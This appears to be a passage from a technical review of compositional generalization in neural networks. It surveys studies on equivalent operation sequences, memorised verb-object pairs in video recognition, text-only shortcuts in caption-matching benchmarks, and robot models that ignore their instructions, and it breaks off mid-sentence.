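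Those 375 pairs are new functions. The mapping determines what each symbol becomes and the rearrangement determines where it goes, so no two pairs can have the same effect. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that the model succeeded because the two operations act on separate features of the input. But when both operations are mappings, the second has to work on the output of the first. A direct model has to do both in a single pass through its layers, so it needs a copy of each mapping in a late enough layer. On this view, direct models sometimes appear to combine mappings because of equivalence, and otherwise fail partly because of the limits of a single pass.

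*Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) provides further counterevidence by deliberately mislabelling one of two equivalent pairs of operations. The experiment used four operations: add 5, add 1, subtract 2 and subtract 8. Of the 16 ordered pairs, 14 had correct answers in training. The pair "subtract 2, subtract 8" was labelled x − 6 instead of x − 10, and the reverse order, "subtract 8, subtract 2", was held out. A network that reuses the equivalent pair's answer will output x − 6, while one that applies the two operations will output x − 10.

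The outcome depended on the size of the initial random weights. Networks that started with larger weights tended to answer x − 6. They had learned ten mappings, one for each pair regardless of order. Networks that started with small weights tended to answer x − 10, because they had learned the four operations separately and combined them. No training pair subtracted 10, so these networks were computing a new function. The experiment had only one held-out pair and used simple arithmetic, but it shows that the training data alone do not determine whether a network reuses a mapping it has already learned or combines the operations.

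### Is reusing an equivalent always a shortcut?

A network may also learn the parts of a task from equivalences between inputs. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) studies a task with three input symbols. A hidden rule combines the first two into an intermediate value, and another rule combines that value with the third symbol to give the answer. The network sees only the inputs and the answer. If two different pairs of opening symbols lead to the same answers whenever the third symbol is the same, the network can treat the pairs as interchangeable and apply what it learned about one to the other.

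With 50 possible symbols, accuracy stayed at chance, about 2%, on inputs that no such substitution could connect to a training example. Among inputs that substitution could connect, the network learned fastest when it had seen two openings give the same output as each other with many different third symbols. Its internal representations of openings with the same intermediate value formed tight clusters. The network had therefore found something like the intermediate value by learning which openings were equivalent. Chang and colleagues call this pattern matching, but it is closer to learning one part of the computation than to storing whole examples.

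Pruthi and colleagues distinguish this from their own question because the task stays the same and only the input is new. Only the input is new, too, in a study by Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in which small Transformers handled unseen pairings of variables and numbers. The networks used the same internal module for addition whether a prompt gave the numbers directly or through variables. These results show that networks can reuse an operation on new data, but not that they can carry out operations in a new order.

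### Module coverage

A network may also fail because training never showed an operation in the place where the test puts it. Pruthi and colleagues call this a problem of module coverage ("module" is their word for an operation). They measure it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way of comparing two distributions:

KL(test ‖ training) = Σᵢ qᵢ × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

For a given position, qᵢ is the share of test sequences with operation i there, and pᵢ is the share of training sequences. The position-wise shift is the average over all k positions:

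D_pos = (1/k) × Σⱼ KL(test at position j ‖ training at position j)

The pair-wise shift, D_pair, applies the KL formula to pairs of neighbouring operations. Here, qᵢ and pᵢ are the shares of all such pairs taken up by one ordered pair, such as filter followed by mode.

Suppose sort and shift each come first in half of the test sequences, but sort comes first in 90% of the training sequences. The divergence for that position is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. The divergence rises to 1.61 if sort comes first in 99% of training sequences, and is infinite if shift never comes first in training. Unlike compound divergence, which cannot exceed 1, this measure grows without limit as an operation needed in the test becomes rarer in training.

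Pruthi and colleagues started with balanced training and test sets, then gradually made the two sets differ in which operations were common at each position. Accuracy fell steadily as this difference, D_pos, grew, for both direct and step-by-step models. It fell faster on the string operations, which they attribute to equivalences that encourage shortcuts. Pair-wise shifts also lowered accuracy on the string operations. On the mappings, they lowered it only in extreme cases, when pairs in the test set were missing from training.

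Making the sets more uneven also reduced the number of distinct sequences from 360 to 50, which could lower accuracy by itself. The researchers therefore trained other models on equally few sequences without any shift in position. On the string operations, the shift still had an effect, though a smaller one.

Ramesh and colleagues had already found an extreme example, in which a step-by-step model was perfect on new sequences if every mapping kept its usual position. When a single mapping moved to a position where it never occurred in training, accuracy fell to 11–13%, barely better than guessing. Writing out the steps did not help, because the model had learned to apply each mapping only at a particular position.

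Coverage and equivalence can also interact. In the padding experiments, direct models with a fixed code for each position stopped improving once about half of the test sequences had equivalents in training. Most of their remaining errors were on sequences that began with the identity operation. The models could not use the equivalents of these sequences, even though they were in the training set.

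Step-by-step models can take shortcuts too. On the string operations, they sometimes gave the right final answer after getting an intermediate result wrong, so they cannot have reached it by following the steps they wrote. On the mappings, the share of correct final answers equalled the share of answers with every step correct. A researcher who checks only final answers would miss this difference.

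### Equivalent programs in LiveCodeBench

The last experiment by Pruthi and colleagues used real programs. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) contains several tests built from programming contest problems. In one test, a model reads a short program and an input and must predict the output. Different contestants solve the same problem in different ways, so their programs are natural examples of composition equivalence.

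Pruthi and colleagues chose nine problems with six programs each and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open language model from 2024, on 100,000 examples. They made three versions of the training data, in which four of the six programs were available for none, five or all nine of the problems. Accuracy rose substantially as more problems had programs in training, but hardly improved on problems with none. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this pattern, so the model was not simply recognising names.

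In one exception, accuracy on the function minLength improved even without equivalents in training, perhaps because the data contained a similar function under another name.

This is weaker evidence than the experiments with invented operations provide. Solutions to the same problem may share whole lines of code, so the model could have benefited from familiar text as well as from a familiar function. The researchers could not control program length, the operations used or module coverage, and they do not claim that equivalence is the only cause. They also had to assume that Llama had not learned to predict program outputs during its original training, and they support this with its score before fine-tuning.

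Llama may have seen the contest problems during training. Jain and colleagues found that DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Codestral did much worse on problems published after certain dates, which suggests that those models had trained on older ones. But if Llama already knew all nine functions, the equivalents would probably make less difference, not more.

### Should "unseen" mean a new function?

Most benchmarks count a sequence as unseen if that exact sequence does not occur in training. Pruthi and colleagues propose to count it only if it computes a function that no training sequence computes. This is the better standard for claims that a model composes. A direct model's score on padded mappings drops from near-perfect to zero when the padding is removed, so the near-perfect score is not strong evidence of composition.

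Sequences with equivalents are still useful, because a wrong answer on one shows that the model failed even when an easier method was available. Reporting the two kinds of sequence separately would be better than discarding one.

The proposal also treats novelty as a property of a whole sequence, when it often depends on the input. "Mode, sort, filter" is a new function compared with "filter, mode, sort", but both give the same output on "banana", so that input cannot show whether a model has learned the difference. A test could instead use only inputs such as "bubble", on which every related training sequence gives a wrong answer. This test would need no threshold, and it would show which old answer a model had reused, much as the stubbornness measure does in COGITAO.

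Equivalence is also hard to check outside small invented languages. Running two programs on 1,000 inputs can prove that they compute different functions but not that they compute the same one, and no procedure can decide equivalence for every pair of programs.

Finally, a test on a new function may still be unfair. If removing every equivalent also removes most of the sequences that end with union and concatenate, a low score could reflect poor coverage rather than an inability to compose. Researchers who adopt the proposal should therefore report D_pos and D_pair alongside the share of equivalents.

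## How can memorised action-object pairs be detected?

The best way to detect memorised action-object pairs is to examine a model's wrong answers, because a model that has memorised such pairs tends to answer a new pair with a familiar one. Ahn and colleagues examined the wrong answers of their video models, which have to name both the verb and the object in a short clip and tend to guess the verb from the object. The usual way of scoring such models had hidden much of this problem.

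### Why the object suggests the verb

*C2C* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the main benchmark, Sth-com, which contains 79,465 clips of people handling everyday objects. Its 161 verbs and 248 objects could form 39,928 pairs, but only 5,124 occur in the benchmark, 3,451 of them in the training set.

The training clips are also concentrated on a few of those pairs. For example, 36.8% of the training clips labelled "drawer" show someone opening a drawer. A model that answers "opening" whenever it recognises a drawer would classify more than a third of these clips correctly without using any information about movement.

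Objects are also easier to recognise than verbs. One frame is enough to identify a drawer, but opening and closing it can produce much the same frames in reverse order. Ahn and colleagues argue that the two problems reinforce each other, because the object is easier to recognise and often predicts the verb.

One experiment compared how hard verbs and objects are to learn, using ten of each. All 100 pairs had clips, so missing pairs could not explain the result. A vision Transformer trained from scratch on 2,555 clips learned the objects faster than the verbs and reached higher accuracy on them. The choice of verbs probably widened the difference, because all ten were ways of moving or pushing something, such as "pushing from left to right" and "pushing from right to left", while the objects included a ball, a book and a spoon.

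The experiment in which verb accuracy fell below chance used a model built on CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned images. The training set had 40 clips of each of four verb-object pairs. No verb or object appeared in more than one pair, so in training the object always predicted the verb. The test used the other 12 pairings of these verbs and objects, and random guessing would have got 25% of the verbs right. The model still recognised the objects well.

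A model that always gives an object its training verb would get every verb in this test wrong, because every held-out pair gives the object a different verb. A model trained from scratch also fell below chance, so the effect does not require pretraining.

However, both labels in this training set could be predicted from either the object alone or the movement alone, so nothing showed that the verb label referred to the movement. A model that relied on movement alone would have got the verbs right and the objects wrong. The experiment therefore shows which cue the models used when either was sufficient, but not how much they rely on it when the training data include several verbs for the same object.

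### Counting familiar wrong answers

To study the full benchmark, Ahn and colleagues defined two ratios. Both consider only the clips of held-out pairs that a model gets wrong:

false seen prediction (FSP) = wrong answers that name a seen pair / all wrong answers

false co-occurrence prediction (FCP) = wrong answers that name a frequent pair / all wrong answers

A frequent pair is one whose number of training clips is more than one standard deviation above the average for seen pairs.

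Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 held-out clips wrong. If 44 of its wrong answers are seen pairs, and 20 of those are frequent pairs, FSP is 63% and FCP is 29%. Ahn and colleagues found about the same values when they built C2C, a model developed by Li and colleagues, on CLIP. During training, its FSP rose from 53% to 63% and its FCP from 26% to 29%, while its accuracy on seen pairs exceeded its accuracy on held-out pairs by a growing margin.

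Seen pairs make up 8.6% of all possible answers, so wrong answers chosen at random would give an FSP of about 9%. But even a model that had memorised nothing would probably score higher, because sensible pairs are more likely both to occur in training and to be reasonable wrong guesses.

The individual errors are more revealing. C2C misclassified 60 of 87 clips of someone closing a drawer, and it labelled 31 of those 60 "opening drawer". Ahn and colleagues built a second benchmark, EK100-com, from videos people recorded in their own kitchens. On it, C2C misclassified about four-fifths of the "put knife" clips, most often as "take knife".

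Not every error that raises FSP involves a shortcut. When the correct answer was "squeezing plastic bag", the model's most common mistake was "squeezing bag", which is a seen pair but nearly correct. Some labels were also misleading. In one group of clips labelled "paper", the model often answered "pencil", and nearly all of those clips showed someone covering a pencil with paper. Ahn and colleagues left that group out of their list of typical failures.

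### The compositional gap

A third measure asks whether a model does better on whole pairs than its separate accuracies for verbs and objects would suggest:

compositional gap = pair accuracy − (verb accuracy × object accuracy)

For example, if a model gets 50% of verbs and 80% of objects right, and success on one is unrelated to success on the other, it should get 50% × 80% = 40% of pairs right. If it actually gets 35% right, the gap is −5 percentage points. Here are the results for C2C on Sth-com with two pretrained networks, CLIP and InternVideo2, which learned from video:

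| Pretrained network | Pairs | Verb accuracy | Object accuracy | Pair accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | seen | 63.6% | 67.7% | 46.3% | +3.2 |
| CLIP | held out | 54.4% | 56.1% | 30.1% | −0.4 |
| InternVideo2 | seen | 70.4% | 70.0% | 51.5% | +2.2 |
| InternVideo2 | held out | 63.3% | 63.4% | 39.5% | −0.6 |

The model gains two or three points from getting verbs and objects right together on seen pairs, but none on held-out pairs. This is consistent with it having learned which words go together in training rather than a general way to combine them.

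The gap is poor evidence by itself, because it measures only whether correct verbs and correct objects tend to occur on the same clips. A perfect model has a gap of zero, since 100% − (100% × 100%) = 0. A model can have a large positive gap without composing. For example, if half the clips are blurred, and the model gets both words right on the sharp clips and both wrong on the blurred ones, its verb, object and pair accuracies are all 50% and the gap is +25 points.

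The negative values in the table also depend on how the gap is averaged. When Ahn and colleagues calculated the gap for each pair separately and averaged the results, so that every pair counted equally, C2C's gaps on held-out pairs became slightly positive, at +0.16 with CLIP and +0.14 with InternVideo2. The gap was still larger on seen pairs than on held-out ones, so that difference is a better sign of a problem than a negative value. Ahn and colleagues recommend using the gap only alongside the other measures.

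### How the scoring hid the problem

Earlier studies used closed-world scoring, which lets a model choose only from pairs that occur in the benchmark. Suppose a clip shows someone opening a drawer, but the model gives its highest score to "closing window", which is not in the benchmark. Closed-world scoring skips that answer, and if the next one is "opening drawer", the model is marked correct. Ahn and colleagues prefer open-world scoring, which allows all 39,928 pairs and would count the clip as an error. Open-world scoring is closer to conditions outside a benchmark, where nobody can list in advance the pairs a model will see.

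Researchers also adjusted the scores, because training compares seen pairs only with one another and held-out pairs therefore tend to score lower. Adding a constant to the held-out pairs' scores can compensate for this. Li and colleagues tried the full range of constants and reported the best accuracy on held-out pairs, a choice that requires the test labels. At the extreme that favours held-out pairs, the model can never answer with a seen pair, so false seen predictions are impossible. Accuracy on held-out pairs was 41.0% with this method and 18.7% without a constant, for what appears to be the same version of C2C, built on a smaller video network.

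A fairer method is to choose the constant on separate validation data. When Ahn and colleagues did this with open-world scoring, C2C's accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 30.1% to 34.0% with CLIP, while its accuracy on seen pairs fell from 46.3% to 42.1%. Its compositional gap on held-out pairs rose from −0.4 to +1.7 points, although the network had learned nothing new.

### Pasted objects and reversed clips

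Ahn and colleagues then tried to remove the shortcut with two additions to training. One creates examples of missing pairs by blending an object from a still frame of one clip into the moving parts of another, so a clip of someone pushing a book can also serve as an example of pushing a cup. It also penalises the model for scoring a common training pair nearly as high as the new pair, or higher.

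The other addition trains the model to use the order of the frames. The model learns to represent a reversed clip differently from the original, and to spread probability more evenly across verbs when the frames are shuffled.

Here is how C2C performed before and after both additions, using open-world scoring and no constant:

| Benchmark and pretrained network | Verbs in held-out pairs | Held-out pairs | Seen pairs |
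|---|---|---|---|
| Sth-com, CLIP | 54.4% → 59.0% | 30.1% → 33.9% | 46.3% → 45.0% |
| Sth-com, InternVideo2 | 63.3% → 66.7% | 39.5% → 44.0% | 51.5% → 50.2% |
| EK100-com, CLIP | 49.6% → 54.3% | 21.6% → 28.4% | 42.7% → 39.7% |
| EK100-com, InternVideo2 | 57.0% → 59.8% | 30.3% → 37.3% | 47.3% → 41.0% |

On Sth-com with CLIP, FSP at the end of training was 44% instead of 63%. The model also made fewer errors overall, so it mistook about 29% of all held-out clips for a seen pair, instead of about 44%.

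Some of this improvement came from weakening the general preference for seen pairs, which shifting the scores by a constant can also do. With a constant chosen on validation data, the original C2C matched the improved model on held-out pairs (34.0% against 33.9%). But it did worse on seen pairs (42.1% against 45.0%) and on the verbs in held-out pairs (56.6% against 59.0%), so the additions did more than shift the scores.

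The improved model also confused opposite actions, such as folding and unfolding, less often. Ahn and colleagues also report that the similarity between its representations of forward and reversed clips fell from 0.92 to −0.79, and that shuffling the frames reduced its accuracy more than before. The drop in confusion is better evidence that the model had learned to use movement, because the new training directly encouraged the other two changes.

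Under closed-world scoring alone, the additions would have appeared to help very little. They raised C2C's combined score for seen and held-out pairs from 42.8% to 43.2% under closed-world scoring, but from 36.5% to 38.7% under open-world scoring.

### Removing the action, the object or the hands

Another way to detect the shortcut is to keep the object and remove the action. Abdullah, Azad and Rawat (2026), in *Learning to Deny*, collected videos in which, for example, someone holds a marker in front of a board but doesn't write. They tested 20 models that accept both video and text, and asked each to choose from 11 descriptions, including "None". Most models were over 90% accurate when the action took place. When it did not, the best model reached 51.5% and most scored between 20% and 35%.

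People recognised the absence of an action 86.6% of the time, although they had the easier task of judging whether one particular action was missing. The models did much better when a random action replaced the one that fitted the scene, which suggests that the scene had misled them. But a general tendency to accept suggestions may also have contributed to their errors, since models that chose the wrong description were more likely to answer "yes" when asked directly whether the action was taking place.

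*MoHallBench* (2026) uses a similar idea in its multiple-choice questions. It measures how often each verb appears with an object and uses those frequencies to choose a tempting wrong answer.

Tateno, Stergiou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Egocentric Video-Language Models Capture Both Hand- and Object-Centric Cues?*, did the reverse and kept the action but erased either the object or the hands from kitchen videos. The models had to name the verb:

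| Tested on | Original video | Object erased | Hands erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaViLa, trained on first-person video | 18.5% | 12.7% | 10.3% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B, trained on more varied video | 26.9% | 21.0% | 24.3% |
| People | 73.6% | 63.9% | 70.5% |

People chose from only ten verbs, so their scores are not directly comparable with the models', but they also lost more accuracy without the object than without the hands. Relying on an object is therefore not always a shortcut. For example, the way dough changes shape is good evidence of kneading, even though its mere presence is not. LaViLa depended more on the hands, so a model can also rely too heavily on cues other than the object. The test also told each model the object's name, so a model could still guess the usual verb when the object was no longer visible.

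It also helps to compare a model with a rule that doesn't compose. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Yagcioglu, İnce and colleagues, 2024) divided kitchen videos so that atom divergence was below 0.02 and compound divergence above 0.6. Models received three clips with descriptions and had to predict the next action. The best trained model named the next object correctly 45.4% of the time, but repeating the last object mentioned was right 57.2% of the time. For verbs, the same rule was right 2.4% of the time and the best model 15.4%. The object score alone would therefore be weak evidence of whether a model could combine verbs and objects.

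### An agent that learned to lift

An older study, *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019), had a much better result. It trained a simulated agent to follow written instructions in a virtual room. The agent learned by trial and error, with a reward for each success, and its network had no parts designed specifically for composition. In training, the agent had to find every object in a set but lift only some of them. In the test, it had to lift the others, and its accuracy was nearly perfect.

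Asking the agent to lift an object it has only practised finding is a good test for memorised pairs. For example, it might have practised finding and lifting a pencil, but only finding a spaceship. If it had chosen its action from the object alone, it would have gone up to the spaceship and looked at it without lifting it. In another experiment, the agent practised lifting every object but putting only some of them on a bed or a tray. It then put the remaining objects in the right place over 90% of the time.

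The training data probably explain part of the contrast with video recognition. In the four-by-four video experiment, each object had only one verb, so a model could ignore the movement. Hill and colleagues' agent had to find certain objects in some trials and lift the same objects in others, so it had to use the verb to earn every reward. The tasks also differed, because the agent was given the verb in its instruction and did not have to recognise it from movement.

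Hill and colleagues varied the environment to find out what helped. One factor was the number of different objects in training, which they tested with instructions such as "find something that is not a box". The room always contained two objects, so random choice would give 50%:

| Objects used with "not" in training | Accuracy with other objects |
|---|---|
| 6 | 40% |
| 40 | 60% |
| 100 | 78% |

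With six objects, the agent was more likely to go to the object it should have avoided. These numbers are not a general minimum, because *Systematic Generalisation through Task Temporal Logic and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports systematic use of negation after only six training instructions, using a formal language instead of English.

The agent's point of view also affected how well it generalised. In a smaller version of the putting task, the agent practised putting three objects on a bed and was tested on seven others. It succeeded 63% of the time in the virtual room, but only 40% in a flat grid seen from above. When Hill and colleagues centred the view of the grid on the agent, accuracy rose to 60%. They suggest that this helped because the agent always appeared in the same place in its view. Further experiments indicated that just hiding part of the grid did not have the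 same effect.

Movement also improved generalisation. For instructions that combined a colour and a shape, such as "find a red ball", an agent that could move around got every held-out combination right. A nearly identical network that chose between two objects in a single still image scored 80%. The moving agent saw each object from many angles and distances, so its training data was more varied for the same set of instructions.

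Hill and colleagues neither claim that their agent was fully systematic nor explain why these conditions helped. They also point out that lifting in the virtual room did not depend on an object's shape. The agent could lift a spaceship with much the same movements as a pencil, so "lift" was an unusually easy action to reuse.

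## Can a model pass while ignoring part of its input?

A model can pass while ignoring part of its input if the rest is enough to find the right answer. Hill and colleagues' simulated agent needed both the verb and the object in its instruction to earn every reward, but many tests can be passed with less. Models that never see the pictures have outscored CLIP on tests of matching captions to pictures, and robots have completed tasks when the only instruction was "Do something". The most striking robot failures date from 2025, and some newer systems do much better.

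### Choosing a caption without the picture

In a typical image-caption test of composition, a model gets an image and two captions that differ only slightly. For example, one caption might describe a girl in white and a man in black, while the other swaps the colours. To choose the right caption, the model should have to work out which colour goes with which person. Most of these tests were designed for models like CLIP, which converts the image and each caption into a list of numbers and picks the caption whose list is more similar to the image's.

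Researchers at first made the wrong captions automatically, by replacing, swapping or shuffling words in correct ones. This produced captions such as "The grass is eating the horse" and "There is a words", which anyone can reject without a picture. In *SUGARCREPE*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested two models that saw only the text, one that rated how plausible a sentence was and one that checked its grammar. These models beat the best of 17 versions of CLIP on nine of ten existing test tasks.

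To fix this problem, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write fluent, sensible wrong captions for a new test, SugarCrepe, and removed any that fit the image. They then discarded examples so that the differences between each text-only model's scores for the correct and wrong captions were balanced around zero, with the wrong caption scoring higher as often as the correct one. This lowered both text-only models' accuracy to about 50%, which is chance. When the wrong caption swapped two objects, the best version of CLIP scored 67.5%, compared with 99% for people.

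A popular way of improving CLIP, training it to reject wrong captions, also helped much less on the new test, SugarCrepe. Training on captions with replaced words raised accuracy on old-style captions of that kind from 77.1% with ordinary fine-tuning to 94.5%, but accuracy on SugarCrepe's replaced words rose only from 84.8% to 88.3%. With negated captions, the old-style score rose from 61.2% to 99.5%, presumably because the model had learned that a caption containing "no" or "not" was always wrong.

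### Why the repair was not enough

Two years later, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, showed that a text-only model could still pass SugarCrepe. They trained a model to write captions and then tested it without the images. It averaged 79.0%, or 82.4% after further training on COCO, the collection of captioned photographs from which SugarCrepe was made. The standard version of CLIP, which did see the images, averaged 72.9%:

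| Change in the wrong caption | CLIP, with image | Text-only model, trained further on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Object added | 77.2% | 97.8% |
| Attribute added | 68.2% | 99.3% |
| Object replaced | 90.9% | 71.6% |
| Attribute replaced | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| Relation replaced | 69.2% | 81.6% |
| Objects swapped | 61.4% | 74.4% |
| Attributes swapped | 64.0% | 78.4% |

Length explains much of the result for added objects and attributes. A language model calculates the probability of a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its words, so extra words usually make the sentence less probable. When the wrong caption contained an extra object, the language model LLaMA-13B gave the correct caption the higher probability 92.0% of the time. After Udandarao and colleagues corrected for length, this fell to 16.3%. But with only two captions, always picking the less probable one would then have been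 right 83.7% of the time, so the corrected probabilities were still a clue to the correct caption, but in the opposite direction.

CLIP outperformed the text-only model only on replaced objects and attributes, where recognising what is in the picture may be enough. It did worse than the text-only model on swaps, which depend most on how the parts fit together. Even a score of 75% on swaps is therefore weak evidence of composition, although these results do not prove that CLIP itself relied on the wording.

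Filtering failed because it removes only patterns the filtering model can detect. The grammar checker Hsieh and colleagues used for filtering averaged 52.7% on SugarCrepe, but two closely related models averaged 67.8% and 68.5%, and another language model reached 79.5%. The underlying problem was that people wrote the correct captions and ChatGPT wrote the incorrect ones. Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking both kinds of caption from the same source and using several captions for each image.

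A later version of the test, SugarCrepe++, requires a model to rank two differently worded correct captions above the wrong one. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) considers this version harder and more meaningful than the original, but warns that many methods for improving CLIP train on COCO, the source of both tests.

### Two images and two captions

A stronger safeguard is to use two images and two captions and require the model to match them correctly. If s(c, i) is the similarity between caption c and image i, choosing the right caption for both images requires

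s(c₁, i₁) > s(c₂, i₁) and s(c₂, i₂) > s(c₁, i₂)

A text-only model gives a caption the same score whatever the image. To pass, it would have to rate c₁ above c₂ for one image and c₂ above c₁ for the other, so it always fails. Similarly, a model that ignores the captions cannot choose the right image for both captions.

Paired-image tests only work well if the two images are similar. Delisle and Perona (2026), in *CompoSET*, found that paired images in earlier tests differed in 97% of their pixels on average, so a model could often tell them apart without noticing the detail in question. They made 1,776 pairs that differed by a single edit, such as a red tin becoming blue, which changed about 8% of the pixels. All 22 models they tested scored at or below chance, although the models had done well on earlier tests.

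Random guessing would score 25% on choosing captions and about 17% on choosing both captions and images correctly. A model can score below chance if it barely distinguishes the two images, because it will then tend to choose the same caption for both. The low scores therefore suggest that these models mostly missed the edited detail.

All 22 models encode images and captions separately, as CLIP does, which makes them useful for searching large collections. The result may not apply to generative models, which process an image and a question together. Generative models need a different scoring method, so Delisle and Perona scored them separately.

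### When the scene reveals the task

A vision-language-action model controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. Developers usually start with a model pretrained on images and text, then fine-tune it on demonstrations of the robot's tasks.

As *LangForce* found, a robot model can do nearly as well without instructions when the test scenes are familiar. This happens when each scene in the demonstrations goes with only one task, so that

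P(movement | scene, instruction) = P(movement | scene)

Training then gives the model no reason to use the instruction.

LIBERO, the most widely used benchmark for these models, has 40 simulated tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the training tasks with the objects moved very slightly. They made larger changes to the objects' appearance and position, the wording of the instruction, the task and the surroundings, and the scores of models that had achieved above 90% fell to as low as 0%.

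Moved objects and changed tasks caused the collapse. Two models, OpenVLA and π0, never succeeded when the researchers moved the target object more than 0.2 units. The newer π0.5 tolerated about twice that distance. This shows that the models had memorised where to reach, but a robot could fail this test even if it understood the instruction perfectly.

Other trials tested more directly whether the model used the instruction. When Zhou and colleagues replaced it with a string of random letters, the robot made almost the same movements as before. When they asked for salad dressing but had replaced it with alphabet soup, the robot grasped the soup. In another example, a model could put a bowl on a stove and turn the stove on, but consistently failed when asked to do one after the other. That looks like a failure of composition, though one example of a longer task is limited evidence.

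### Most of the LIBERO-Plus drop was not about composition

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models with seven kinds of change and reported drops from 95% to below 30%. The largest drops came mainly from moving the camera or changing the robot's starting position. The table shows their results for two models, along with newer results for π0.5 listed by Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*:

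| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | 96.9% |
| Camera | 59.7% | 15.8% | 72.0% |
| Robot's starting position | 37.2% | 6.6% | 76.6% |
| Wording of instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 86.5% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 96.1% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 95.2% |
| Sensor noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 86.7% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 86.0% |

Moving the camera changes how the scene looks, but the robot still has to do the same thing to the same object. The drop below 30% is therefore evidence that the model's vision is fragile, not that it fails to recombine parts. By 2026, π0.5 had also overcome much of this weakness.

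Rewording the instruction did relatively little harm to most models, but this may not mean that they understood it well. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks and much worse only on the group with the longest tasks. When they changed the request within a familiar scene, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, success fell nearly to zero and the robots still tended to go for the original object.

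### "Do something"

Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, replaced every LIBERO instruction with a generic command:

| Instruction | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.15% | 95.15% |
| Same words in random order | 89.35% | 95.20% |
| "Do something" | 26.25% | 46.90% |
| Blank | 25.20% | 50.05% |

π0.5 completed nearly half the tasks without any information about what they were. It failed at most of the others, so it did use the original instructions to some extent.

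However, a model can use an instruction without composing its meaning. With only 40 tasks, it can memorise a routine for each and treat the instruction as a label for the routine, much as Fodor and Pylyshyn's phrase book pairs whole phrases with translations. The label still identifies the right routine when its words are scrambled.

### Following some words and not others

A robot may also use only part of its instruction. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Up Strategically*, trained robots on demonstrations that paired each colour with one type of object, such as blue with stars and red with cups. They then asked for a blue cup when only a blue star and a red cup were available. A robot that reached for the star was following the colour, and one that reached for the cup was following the object. For any two kinds of word, the researchers measured

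dominance = (N₁ − N₂) / (N₁ + N₂)

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of trials in which the robot followed each kind. For colour and object, π0.5 scored 57.3%, so it followed the colour in about 79% of these trials. Colour ranked first, or tied for first, in all six models tested, while verbs and sizes usually ranked low.

Qi and colleagues then collected more varied demonstrations of the neglected kinds of word. When all five kinds varied, 400 demonstrations chosen this way worked better than 800 chosen by other methods. But when only verbs and sizes varied, the approach did worse with π0.5 than choosing demonstrations at random, reaching 51% compared with 68%.

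Tsagkas and colleagues observed a real robot neglecting the verb in its instructions. In one experiment, the robot learned to rotate a carrot and to move a banana backwards, and then had to rotate the banana and move the carrot backwards. Across four experiments like this, the π0.5 model scored 95.8% on the original pairs but 38.2% on the swapped ones. Each trial gave one point for choosing the right object, one for the right action and one for completing the task, so choosing only the right object would earn 33%. The robot usually chose the right object but repeated the action it had learned for that object, much as the video models guessed a verb.

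Tsagkas and colleagues also built a model that processes the object's location and the action separately. It scored 91.7% on the swapped pairs. As with the separate subnetworks for image attributes, the designers had built in the separation that the task required.

### A direct test of composition

In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) demonstrated every skill to the robot but only some combinations of skills. In one task, the robot had to pick up one of four coloured cubes and put it on one of four coloured plates. The demonstrations covered only the four same-colour pairs, leaving 12 for the test. In another task, the robot had to put one of two cubes on one of two plates and also press one of two buttons. The demonstrations covered two of the eight combinations.

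The researchers compared standard fine-tuning with their own method, CRAFT, using π0.5, π0 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7:

| Task and model | Seen, standard | Held out, standard | Seen, CRAFT | Held out, CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, π0.5 | 100% | 8.4% | 99.0% | 84.2% |
| Pick and place, π0 | 100% | 2.8% | 94.0% | 64.3% |
| Pick and place, GR00T | 98.8% | 1.1% | 99.0% | 72.1% |
| Pick, place and press, π0.5 | 100% | 0.7% | 99.7% | 62.6% |
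| Pick, place and press, π0 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 95.3% | 40.7% |
| Pick, place and press, GR00T | 97.7% | 1.1% | 99.3% | 31.9% |

The model could infer the task from the scene here too, but only once the robot had started. Whenever the robot held a blue cube in the demonstrations, it next went to the blue plate, so the model no longer needed the instruction at that point. In an example from a real robot, the model with standard fine-tuning correctly picked up the blue cube but put it on the blue plate when the instruction called for the green plate.

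Two other ways of fine-tuning raised π0.5's success on held-out pairs of cubes and plates. Limiting how much training could change the pretrained part of the model raised it to 46.3%, and strengthening the influence of the instruction raised it to 66.5%. Neither method got above 7% with the other two models.

### How one scene with two instructions helps

CRAFT pairs an image from a demonstration with a different instruction. For example, the image might show the robot holding a blue cube, and the new instruction might be to put the cube on the green plate. If the correct movement depends on the instruction, a model that uses only the image cannot be right for both the original instruction and the new one.

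The difficulty is that nobody has demonstrated the correct movement for the new pairing. The robot has put a green cube on the green plate, but its arm was in a different position at the time, so it cannot simply copy the movement. CRAFT gets around this by having the model represent two things separately: the skill it needs now, which it works out from the image and the instruction, and the current state of the scene, which it gets from the image alone. Training then proceeds as follows:

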